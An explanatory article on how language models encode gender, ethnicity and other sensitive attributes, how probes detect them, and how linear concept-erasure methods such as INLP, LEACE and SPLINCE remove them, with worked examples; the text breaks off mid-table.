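# Locating Gender, Ethnicity and Identity Inside AI Models: Protective and Harmful Uses

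## How sensitive attributes are encoded in a model and how they are found

AI models that process text or images convert each input into long lists of numbers and compute their answers from those lists. Someone with access to these numbers can often use them to predict the gender, ethnicity, nationality or religion of the person the input is about, even if nobody designed the model to record this information. Sensitive attributes are characteristics like these, which employers, lenders or public bodies can wrongly use to treat people differently. Researchers have developed methods to find where a model encodes a sensitive attribute, remove it, and test whether the model's decisions depend on it.

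An employer might screen résumés with a large language model. An engineer can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes for each résumé to predict whether the applicant is a man or a woman. The engineer can then use the probe to remove gender from those numbers before the model makes its recommendation. An auditor can use it to check whether recommendations change when the gender signal does. A manager who prefers men can use the same probe to sort applicants by gender, including those who left out their names and pronouns. Work on sensitive attributes is dual-use, meaning it can both protect people and harm them, from its first step, because removing an attribute or testing for it generally starts with learning to detect it.

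Résumés contain many cues that such a probe could detect. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) filled in each of 2,484 anonymised résumés in twelve ways, one for each combination of two genders and six racial groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same, and only the name and honorific, the pronouns, a line on affiliations and languages, and some gender-coded descriptions differed. When told to judge the entire profile, language models gave the male versions a higher mean salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and evaluator role, by 0.98% to 2.82% of the female mean.

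### Representations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites every list using information from the surrounding text. The list for one token at one layer is called a representation, and also a "vector", "activation" or "embedding". Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, worked with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google that they describe as having 35 layers and 2,560 numbers per token. A 500-token résumé would give 17,500 representations. To get one list for a whole document, researchers usually average the lists for all its tokens or take the last token's list.

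A list of 2,560 numbers fixes a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. A direction is an arrow in that space, also written as a list of numbers. If points for texts about women tend to lie further along an arrow than points for texts about men, that arrow is an attribute direction for gender. A point's position along the arrow is a single number called its projection, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a gender direction of this kind in word embeddings, an older technique that gave each word one fixed list whatever its context. Current models compute a new list for the same word in every sentence and at every layer, so an attribute direction belongs to a particular layer of a particular model.

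### Why models encode attributes nobody asked for

Language models learn by predicting the next token in large amounts of text, and keeping track of a person's gender improves those predictions. After "Maria handed in", for example, "her" is more likely than "his". Nationality, religion and age also help with prediction when they affect what people write, so a model can learn to encode these attributes without developers labeling them.

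Deleting the obvious words from the input still leaves proxies, other information that predicts the attribute. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added one line to anonymised résumés, stating membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). That line alone produced racial differences in the models' hiring decisions. The researchers concede that a college also signals prestige and region. Their best evidence that race mattered is that the difference shrank when they neutralised a race direction learned from separate, synthetic texts.

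The topic of a conversation can similarly act as a proxy for a user's gender or age. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) studied real chatbot conversations in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* and found that women asked more often about recipes and celebrations, men about AI and sport, and younger users about job searches. A model that responds only to the topic will therefore produce group differences without inferring anyone's gender or age.

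In those conversations, the attributes are those of the person writing, whereas a résumé probe looks for attributes of the person described. These can be different people, as when a male recruiter pastes in a woman's résumé. A chatbot's user model is what its representations encode about the person it is talking to, and the signals of that person's attributes are mostly indirect. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared two such signals, the name with which a user signs off and a writing style associated with women or men. Probes recovered the gender of the sign-off name with an accuracy of 0.717 at best, but told the two styles apart with an accuracy above 0.960 as far as layer 28. The names had no effect on what the model wrote, so a model can encode an attribute without using it.

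Both cases concern membership of a group rather than the identity of an individual. A probe for gender might predict that a message comes from a woman, which describes half of humanity, but it doesn't recognise when two messages come from the same woman. The same is true of probes for ethnicity. However, combining several group attributes can considerably reduce the number of people who could have written a message.

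### Probes and differences in means

To train a probe, a researcher gathers texts with known labels, runs them through the model without altering it, and saves the representation $z$ of each text at a chosen layer. The usual probe is logistic regression:

$$p(y=1 \mid z) = \sigma(w^\top z + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $y=1$ might stand for "female". The list $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $z$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels, and the researcher then measures accuracy on texts held out of training. The weights $w$ are an attribute direction. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits this formula separately at each layer it examines. This is common practice because researchers don't know in advance which layer will make an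 attribute easiest to read. The best layer was the fifth for sign-off names in *It's How You Ask* and the eighteenth for nationality in the work of Jackson and colleagues.

A simpler method needs no training at all. Average the representations of one group, average those of the other, and subtract:

$$d = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Suppose a toy model represents each résumé as two numbers. Two résumés from women are at (5, 6) and (7, 6), so their mean is (6, 6). Two from men are at (2, 3) and (4, 1), so their mean is (3, 2). The women's mean minus the men's is (3, 4), and dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction $u$ = (0.6, 0.8). The women's mean projects onto $u$ at 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.4 and the men's at 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, so the midpoint is 5.9.

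A new, anonymous résumé has coordinates (4, 6). Its projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2, which is 1.3 above the midpoint, on the women's side. An employer who wants to discriminate can sort résumés by this number. An engineer who wants a neutral decision needs one more step, which is to subtract 1.3 times $u$ from the point. This moves the point to (3.22, 4.96) and its projection to the midpoint, 5.9.

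Karvonen and Marks used this method, but they divided each entry of the difference by its standard deviation so that a few highly variable entries would not dominate the direction. They computed their race and gender directions from short synthetic decision scenarios and applied them to real résumés, which is a fair test of whether the directions capture the attributes or only the wording of the scenarios.

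A probe's weights and a difference in means can point in different directions. A probe is trained to separate the labels as well as possible, so it can exploit small, reliable quirks of the dataset. The difference in means captures only how the groups' averages differ, including differences unrelated to gender. If the women in the sample are nurses and the men are engineers, both methods will return a direction that partly reflects occupation. Matched texts, which are identical except for the attribute, are the best protection against this.

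### Tracing neurons and learned features

A direction summarises thousands of numbers, so researchers examine individual neurons to find which parts of the model write the information. Neurons are the units inside a layer, and each one adds its own fixed list of numbers to the representation when it is active. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) started from probes for race and ethnicity in three open models of seven to eight billion parameters. They compared each probe direction with the output of every neuron in the last four layers, took the 20 closest neurons, and identified the words each one makes more likely. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made the surnames Li, Huang and Wang more likely, and another did the same for Jamaica, the Caribbean and Trinidad. The information was spread over many neurons, some for group names and others for countries, languages or stereotypes,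 so the search found no single neuron for race that could be switched off.

An alternative is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each representation as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that these features correspond to human concepts more cleanly than neurons do. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned whether this extra step is necessary in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that they could explain the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B on a standard grammar test with about as few neurons as learned features, provided they measured the neurons at the right point inside the layer.

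They then applied the method to what the model infers about its user. In each example, a user mentions a personal fact, such as going to the gym and lifting heavy weights, and asks for the information box of an imaginary Wikipedia biography. Such boxes have fields for gender, country of origin, occupation and religion. The researchers wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, up to one of these fields, so that the next token would be the model's guess. Working backwards from that token, they estimated how much each neuron had contributed to the output's score. To do this, they multiplied the neuron's activity by the output's sensitivity to that activity, using a simplified version of the model with its nonlinear steps held fixed.

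For every neuron they asked how well its contribution separated one class of users from the rest. Their measure is AUROC, the chance that a random example from the class scores above a random example from outside it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Values near 0 are informative too, since they mean that the neuron reliably contributes less for that class. The published scores cover gender only, in three classes, and list neurons with an AUROC above 0.8 or below 0.2 and an average contribution of more than 2.5%. These are some of the clearest:

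| Class of user | Neuron (layer / number) | AUROC | Average contribution, this class | Average contribution, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 24 / 4684 | 1.000 | 5.18% | 0.98% |
| Female | 25 / 5082 | 0.902 | 5.00% | 2.27% |
| Non-binary | 18 / 7765 | 0.999 | 10.00% | 1.81% |
| Non-binary | 20 / 2837 | 0.999 | 2.69% | 0.11% |

Automatically generated descriptions of these neurons mention gender markers, gender identity and pronouns, and, for the last, LGBTQ+ identities. So individual neurons track the model's guess. Seven of the sixteen neurons given for the non-binary class deserve less trust, because they also appear on the paper's own list of units that are active on every task and seem to carry no task-specific information. The dataset is also, as Arora and colleagues say, "relatively contrived", since the user gives a stereotyped hint and the format forces the model to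 answer. They add that the inferences don't occur at a fixed token position, which makes them hard to find in an ordinary conversation.

Sensitive attributes are much harder to detect in ordinary conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on two collections of real chats whose users had reported their own gender, age, ethnicity and other attributes. They scored the probes by macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, weights every group equally and has a maximum of 100. The best scores were around 40 with all groups included and around 70 for balanced pairs of groups. The probes beat guessing in some of the later layers, but scored far lower than probes do on contrived examples. Any claim that a model encodes its user's gender therefore depends heavily on what the user has typed.

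### Does the probe read the model or learn the task?

A high score can come from the probe's own learning. If a probe has enough capacity, it can memorise that "Maria" goes with one label and "John" with the other, using the representation merely to recognise the names. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Alongside the real task they gave the probe a control task, in which every word receives a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Only memorisation can solve it. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

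$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2 on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could learn almost any labelling. For gender, the equivalent control would assign each first name a random label and test whether the probe learns those labels equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probe results.

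Selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on the real task and on a control task with random labels, can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a learned prompt to draw the answer out of the language model itself. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests ranked it the most selective. Each word in a control task keeps the same random label, so predicting the label requires only the word's identity. The representation contains that identity, so it can help a probe predict the labels even though they are random.

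Another control is to run the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model and report only what the trained model adds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why this is needed. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Its example is BERT, an early language model, with random weights and no training. A simple probe on this network still predicted whether film reviews were positive with better than trivial accuracy, because even an untrained network produces different outputs for different words, and a probe can use those differences. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) includes this control in its definition of bias, counting a layer as biased only if gender is significantly easier to extract from it than from the same layer of a randomly initialised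 copy.

Jackson and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles while playing British or Chinese academics, and a probe recovered the nationality with a cross-validated accuracy of 0.968. To check this result, they retrained the probe on 100 random shufflings of the labels, trained a separate classifier on the words and word pairs of the finished texts for comparison, and fitted probes on one family of prompts and tested them on another. These are sensible precautions, but they don't rule out that the probe was partly detecting the prompt's instruction to play a given nationality. The researchers discarded the representations of the prompt's own tokens, but a model draws on its prompt while writing every later token. A comparison of the full texts found no significant differences between the two nationalities, which is consistent with this explanation.

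How researchers split the data matters just as much. If the same person's messages appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can identify the person and appear to detect the group. To prevent this, Neplenbroek and colleagues kept each participant's data in only one of the two sets. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* holds out whole types of scenario so that shared wording cannot help the probe.

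### Is one direction enough?

The toy example used a single arrow with women at one end and men at the other, which often works for binary gender. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (ESANN 2026), Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer asked whether it also works for other groups. They compared linear probes with small neural networks on eight datasets and eleven families of models. They scored each by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a probe finds more members of a group with fewer false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

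Linear probes did slightly better overall, but the difference was too small to matter in practice (an effect size of 0.079). The neural network did better on two datasets, Jigsaw, a large set of online comments, and TwitterAAE, whose labels mark African-American English. On Jigsaw, it kept its advantage when the researchers tested the probes on other datasets, so the advantage was not just overfitting. Jigsaw has ten to twenty times as many training examples as the two comparable collections, which may be too small to reveal nonlinear structure. Schröder and colleagues recommend trying linear probes first, which seems right for finding an attribute. It is harder to tell whether we can safely assume that no nonlinear encoding remains, and the answer determines how thoroughly an attribute can be erased.

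A linear probe is still not a single direction. With several groups it has one list of weights for each. For race and ethnicity, Hu and colleagues used

$$P(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_c^\top h + b_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{w_k^\top h + b_k}}$$

where $h$ is the representation and each group $c$ has its own direction $w_c$. On machine-written toxic statements about four groups, these probes were right about 75% of the time. The differences-in-means method scales up similarly. Three group means give two independent differences, since the third follows from the other two, and in general $k$ groups need up to $k-1$ directions. Someone who removes the arrow from "male" to "female" and nothing else may leave intact whatever distinguishes non-binary people from both. The neuron study points the same way, since the two neurons it links most clearly to non-binary users appear in neither the male nor the female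 list.

Proxies make sensitive attributes harder to locate. Hu and colleagues trained one set of probes on hospital notes that state a patient's race and another on notes that only hint at it through language or country. The explicit probes picked out words such as "Asian" and "African", while the indirect ones picked out Vietnam, Haiti and Moscow, and the neurons behind the two sets only partly overlapped. A direction learned from explicit labels could therefore miss the hints. However, Karvonen and Marks found that their race direction, learned from synthetic scenarios, reduced the effect of a college's name. The two results are compatible if the overlap between label and hint is large for some proxies and small for others, so each proxy has to be tested separately.

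### What the labels record

A probe learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, so its results depend on how people made those labels. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, linear probes predicted gender perfectly for nearly every model on a collection of online biographies. The gender labels came from the pronouns in the text, so the perfect score shows that models encode pronouns. On two hate speech datasets, scores for identity groups fell to between 0.08 and 0.31. Annotators had marked a group only when a post attacked it, so posts that merely mentioned the group counted as negative examples. A probe trained on such data learns to detect something like "target of abuse", and some of its apparent failures may be disagreements about what the label means.

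The clues behind a category can be specific to one dataset, as the hospital notes show. Among patients recorded as White, the most common language clue was Russian, so the indirect probe for "White" found a direction associated with Russia and Eastern Europe. Anyone who used that direction elsewhere as a general marker of whiteness would be measuring a link to that region instead. When Hu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to infer race from notes with only indirect clues, it assigned 395 of 537 White patients to the Asian category.

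Self-reported labels are better evidence, but people still have to choose them from a fixed list. Neplenbroek and colleagues excluded conversations from people who had answered "Other" or declined to answer, and they note that the groups, which generally follow American usage, "do not always correspond to how people identify themselves". A probe whose only outputs are "male" and "female" will assign one of them to a non-binary applicant, possibly with high confidence, and a system built on the probe will treat that person accordingly.

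Small groups can drop out of the analysis entirely. The hospital dataset has no patients in its category for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients and only three in its category for Native American and Alaska Native patients, so Hu and colleagues had to drop both. Without enough labelled examples, researchers cannot find a direction for such a group, so engineers cannot remove it and auditors cannot test it, even though the model may still encode proxies for the group.

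## Erasing an attribute so that linear classifiers cannot find it

Concept erasure means changing a model's representations so that classifiers can no longer predict an attribute from them, while keeping as much other information as possible. Moving the résumé at (4, 6) to the midpoint between women and men, as we did above, is a simple example of this. In practice, an engineer leaves the model's weights unchanged and inserts one fixed calculation after a chosen layer, so that later layers use the edited representations.

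Most erasure methods target linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of a representation's entries. The usual probes are linear, and so is the last step of many decision systems. That step cannot use gender if no linear classifier can detect it in the step's input. Nonlinear classifiers can often still recover the attribute, and preventing this requires other methods.

### Linear guardedness and equal means

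*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defines representations as linearly guarded if no linear classifier predicts the attribute more accurately than always guessing the most common label. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaces accuracy with loss, the penalty that a classifier's training minimises. Its definition covers every convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. A loss is convex if the penalty for an average of scores is never larger than the average of their penalties.

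Using this definition, they proved that representations are linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same mean representation. Suppose first that the means are equal. A linear classifier gives each representation $E$ a score $w^\top E + b$, so a group's average score is the score of its mean. Because the loss is convex, the classifier's average loss within a group is at least the loss from giving every member that average score. The average score is the same for all groups, so the classifier does no better than a constant guess.

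Now suppose that the means differ. Let $a$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, let $p$ be the share of women, and start logistic regression at the best constant guess, with all weights at zero and a predicted probability of $p$ for everyone. The slope of the average loss with respect to the weights is

$$\operatorname{mean}\big[(p-a)\,E\big] = -\operatorname{Cov}(E,a) = -p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the means for women and men. If they differ, the slope is not zero, and a small shift of the weights towards $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss. So the classifier beats the constant guess. The same line shows that equal means and zero covariance with the attribute are one condition, since $p(1-p)$ is never zero when both groups are present.

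Because the guarantee concerns loss rather than accuracy, a linear classifier may still identify gender accurately after erasure. In a dataset with equally many men and women, for example, a representation might have a single entry that is 0 for every man, −1 for nine women in ten, and 9 for the tenth. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. Yet the rule "anyone below −0.5 is a woman" is right for 95% of people. An employer who interviewed everyone above −0.5 would see all of the men but only a tenth of the women. Equal means guarantee equal average scores but not equal selection rates. The guarantee also holds only over the whole dataset, so gender may still be detectable within a subgroup such as nurses.

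### Repeated projection

Earlier researchers had tried to hide attributes during training, by setting the model against a second network that guessed the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg found in 2018 that fresh classifiers of the same design could often still extract it. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which edits finished representations instead. In each round, the engineer trains a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict the attribute, then removes the component along $w$ from every representation:

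$$E \leftarrow E - \frac{w^\top E}{w^\top w}\,w$$

This makes the classifier useless, because its weighted sum is now zero for everyone. A new classifier may find the attribute along another direction, so the engineer repeats the round until no classifier beats guessing.

A small example with equal numbers of women and men shows why one round is rarely enough. The representations $E=(e_1,e_2)$ have an overall mean of (0, 0). The women's mean is (1, 0.5) and the men's is (−1, −0.5), a difference of (2, 1). Across everyone, $e_1$ has a variance of 4, $e_2$ has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is diag(4, 1). A classifier fitted by least squares divides each entry of the difference by that entry's variance, so its weights are proportional to (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1). Removing that direction shrinks the difference in means from (2, 1) to (1.2, −0.6), which a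 second classifier can still detect. The second round removes the remaining direction and puts every point at (0, 0), which erases all other information along with gender.

Real representations have more dimensions that can be removed. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of erasure on word embeddings, using the 7,500 most "male" and 7,500 most "female" of the 150,000 most common words. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The initial 100% is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen and labelled the words by their position along the direction from "she" to "he".

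The equivalence with equal means suggests a shortcut, removing the difference in means with a single projection. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that this guarded gender about as well as INLP's 35 rounds and disturbed the rest of the space less, judging by how many words kept their nearest neighbours. INLP scored better on one standard test of word associations. The researchers still preferred the single projection, partly because most of INLP's effects appeared only after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, which suggests that the later rounds were removing other information.

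### Erasure as a game

INLP finds the best classifier first and chooses an edit to defeat it afterwards. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, made the two choices part of one minimax game:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}_k}\;\sum_n \ell\big(a_n,\; w^\top Q E_n\big)$$

The predictor minimizes the total loss $\ell$ by adjusting its weights $w$. The eraser maximizes the same loss by adjusting $Q$, which belongs to the set $\mathcal{Q}_k$ of orthogonal projections that remove $k$ dimensions. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point in the space that remains. To limit damage to the representation, the engineer chooses the smallest $k$ that achieves the highest possible loss.

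For linear regression, the exact solution to the game is to remove the covariance between the representations and the attribute. When the attribute has two groups, this covariance lies along the difference in means, which is (2, 1) in the small example, so one projection is enough. Ravfogel and colleagues used the same comparison to show that INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary, because the first direction it removes when using linear regression is generally not this one.

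"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" gives no exact solution for logistic regression. The problem is difficult because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so an optimiser cannot move smoothly from one to another. The paper's method, R-LACE, enlarges the set of projections to include such averages. It then alternates between improving the predictor and improving the eraser, returning to the enlarged set after each step. On word embeddings, removing a single dimension was enough to visibly mix the "male" and "female" words.

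### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues noticed that guardedness restricts only what an eraser removes. If the matrix $Q$ multiplies the centred representations, they are linearly guarded exactly when

$$Q\,\operatorname{Cov}(E,a)=0$$

This condition leaves open where the edited points end up. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) uses that freedom to make the average squared change as small as possible, and the answer is a formula with no training loop:

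$$r(E) = E - \Sigma^{1/2}\, P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}\,(E-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all representations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each entry varies and how entries vary together. $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the square root of that matrix, and $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ is the inverse of the root, ignoring directions in which the data do not vary. $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the direction given by $\Sigma^{+1/2}\operatorname{Cov}(E,a)$, or directions if there are more than two groups.

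Reading from the right, the formula centres the representation and whitens it, rescaling the space so that every direction has variance 1. $P$ then picks out the part that covaries with the attribute. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original representation.

In the small example, the root of diag(4, 1) is diag(2, 1) and its inverse is diag(0.5, 1). Whitening turns the difference in means from (2, 1) into (1, 1), and the projection onto (1, 1) is a matrix with 0.5 in every position. The three factors multiply to

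$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

LEACE multiplies the centred point by this matrix and subtracts the result from the original point. Multiplying the difference in means by the matrix gives (0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1, 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = (2, 1), which is the whole difference, so LEACE removes all of it. A person at (3, 0) loses (1.5, 0.75) and moves to (1.5, −0.75).

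The matrix maps each point to (1, 0.5) multiplied by the score $s = 0.5e_1 + e_2$. The variance of $s$ is 0.25 × 4 + 1 = 2, and the squared length of (1, 0.5) is 1.25, so the average squared change is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. Orthogonal projection removes each point's component along (2, 1), so its average squared change is the variance in that direction, (4 × 4 + 1 × 1)/5 = 3.4. LEACE therefore erases the same difference with about a quarter less squared change.

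The score $s$ also explains why LEACE changes the data less. Its weights, 0.5 and 1, are those of the least-squares classifier in INLP's first round. INLP moves points along those weights, whereas LEACE subtracts from each entry the part predicted from the score, which moves points along the difference in means. Some people move further than under orthogonal projection. For example, a person at (0, 2) loses (2, 1) instead of (0.8, 0.4). Such people are rarer than those far out along $e_1$, where LEACE makes the smaller change, so the average change is smaller. *LEACE* proves that the same edit is the smallest for every distance based on an inner product.

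Belrose and colleagues tested gender erasure on the last layer of BERT, using a collection of short biographies labeled with gender and profession. After LEACE removed one dimension, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close to this result but took about a hundred times as long, and INLP did not reach chance with a small edit.

The researchers then measured how the edit affected profession prediction. They measured bias by comparing how often the classifier recognised the women and the men in each profession, then taking the root mean square of the differences across professions. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women dropped from 0.867 to 0.392. However, when the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the edited representations, accuracy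 recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting reversed about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap, although the edited representations still had equal means for women and men. An engineer who retrains a classifier after erasure therefore has to measure the gap again.

Later layers can also rebuild an attribute from traces left after an edit at one layer. To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit the erasers in layer order because each edit changes the next layer's inputs. They tested scrubbing on parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), not on gender. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, scrubbing with LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The same procedure with orthogonal projections raised the error to 3.24, so the size of each edit matters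 a lot when edits accumulate. At some layers LEACE made the representations grow without limit, and they had to blend it with an orthogonal projection to keep the representations stable.

LEACE remains a standard component. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses an orthogonal version of it as the first of two stages, and *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives it as a special case of a more general framework.

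### Keeping what the task needs

LEACE makes the smallest edit without considering what the representation will be used for. If most professors in a dataset are men, the directions for "professor" and "man" lie close together, and erasing one damages the other. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, measured this on biographies, using a training set in which 90% of professors were men and 90% of the others were women. LEACE left 7% of the squared covariance between the representations and the label "professor". Spectral attribute removal (SAL), a 2023 method that removes the covariance with the attribute by orthogonal projection, left 0.1%.

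Their alternative, which Holstege and colleagues named SPLINCE, adds a second condition. With $y$ for the task label, it makes the smallest edit that satisfies

$$Q\,\operatorname{Cov}(E,a)=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q\,\operatorname{Cov}(E,y)=\operatorname{Cov}(E,y)$$

A linear edit can remove gender from a model's representations and keep a task label only if the representations' covariances with the two point in different directions.

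Suppose that in the small example the task label covaries with $e_1$ alone, along (1, 0). LEACE would turn (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.25). SPLINCE has to keep (1, 0) and delete (2, 1), and in two dimensions only one matrix does both:

| Method | Where it sends the point $(e_1, e_2)$ | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | $(e_1-2e_2)\times(0.2, -0.4)$ | 3.4 |
| LEACE | $(e_1-2e_2)\times(0.5, -0.25)$ | 2.5 |
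| SPLINCE | $(e_1-2e_2)\times(1, 0)$ | 5 |

All three methods keep the same number, $e_1-2e_2$, and differ only in the direction along which they place it. A new linear model trained on the edited points can scale its weights to compensate, so its predictions are the same in all three cases. Holstege and colleagues proved this for any two projections that delete the same directions, provided that the loss has a unique minimum and the training is unregularised, with no penalty on large weights. SPLINCE therefore has no advantage over LEACE when an engineer only refits the last layer this way.

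The choice also matters in two other situations. The first is when the model is trained with regularisation, which penalises the large weights needed to use information that an edit has shrunk. The second is when the engineer leaves the later layers unchanged, as is usual with large language models, because those layers were trained on the original arrangement. In the experiment with professors, the researchers refitted with regularisation and tested on data in which gender and profession were unrelated. As the link between the two in the training data grew stronger, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the worst-served group.

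On all 28 professions, where the link with gender is probably weaker, SPLINCE lost its advantage. Without refitting, it reached 81.11% accuracy with a gap of 12.36 points between women and men, compared with 81.07% and 12.12 points for LEACE and 81.31% and 14.20 points without erasure. After refitting, SPLINCE, LEACE and SAL were statistically indistinguishable. Without refitting, SPLINCE and LEACE narrowed the gap by about two points, far less than LEACE did in its original test, so the original result may not carry over to another classifier, even on the same kind of biographies.

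SPLINCE looks more useful for separating stereotypes from facts. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 7B openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the odds of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a score for male stereotype (high for "plumber") and one for factual gender (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). A one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59 in the original model, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE, where 1 means no effect. For the factual gender score, the multipliers were 15.71 in the original model, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE.

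SPLINCE protected the factual signal but also strengthened it. When the researchers edited the last nine layers, the factual multiplier reached 78.17. The same side effect appears in the small example, where SPLINCE raises the total variance from 5 to 8. The method also did worse on a pronoun test with 40 professions as the researchers edited more layers. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the task covariance works better than making the smallest edit.

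### Erasure requires identification

All of these methods need data labeled with each person's attribute. INLP and R-LACE train classifiers on the labels, and the LEACE formula contains the covariance between representations and labels. Once fitted, the eraser works without labels, which makes it practical for screening anonymous résumés. But the guarantee covers only data like those used for the fit. If the eraser for gender was fitted on biographies full of pronouns, the group means may still differ after erasure on résumés without pronouns.

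A fitted eraser can also be used to detect the attribute it removes. In the small example, the rows of the LEACE matrix are multiples of (0.5, 1), the weights of the score $s$, so anyone who has the matrix and an unedited representation can calculate that score. Women average 1 and men −1, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If the scores are bell-shaped, sorting people by whether $s$ is positive identifies gender correctly about 84% of the time. A company that publishes a LEACE eraser for a two-group attribute has therefore also published a probe for the same layer, and anyone who can switch the eraser off can use that probe to sort people.

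Belrose and colleagues derived a variant of LEACE that changes the representations less but needs each person's label at the moment of the edit. It subtracts the difference between the mean of the person's group and the overall mean, which here is (1, 0.5) for women and (−1, −0.5) for men. The average squared change is 1.25, half that of ordinary LEACE. An engineer who wants to protect people while changing the representations as little as possible therefore has a reason to collect the same data that a discriminating employer would want.

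### Erasing without attribute labels

Many organisations do not hold such labels, because of privacy rules or because nobody ever asked. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, replaced them with text that people write about themselves. Their method, H-SAL, takes pairs made up of a representation $E$ of the text the system judges and a representation $h$ of its author's self-description. It calculates how the two vary together:

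$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i\,h_i^\top$$

Singular value decomposition then ranks the directions in $E$ by how strongly they covary with the self-descriptions, and H-SAL removes the top $k$ by orthogonal projection. The researchers used $k=50$ in their main tests. Ordinary SAL does the same with attribute labels in place of $h$, so it finds only a few directions. One run of H-SAL is meant to cover several attributes at once, because a biography may mention a home town, an employer and a native language.

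The test used four communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Classifiers predicted whether an answer was helpful, using representations from BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and no user appeared in both the training and the test data. The gap measures how unevenly a classifier recognises helpful and unhelpful answers from different groups. These are averages over the three models, with gaps in percentage points:

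| Attribute and community | Gap, no erasure | Gap, SAL with labels | Gap, H-SAL | Accuracy, no erasure → H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
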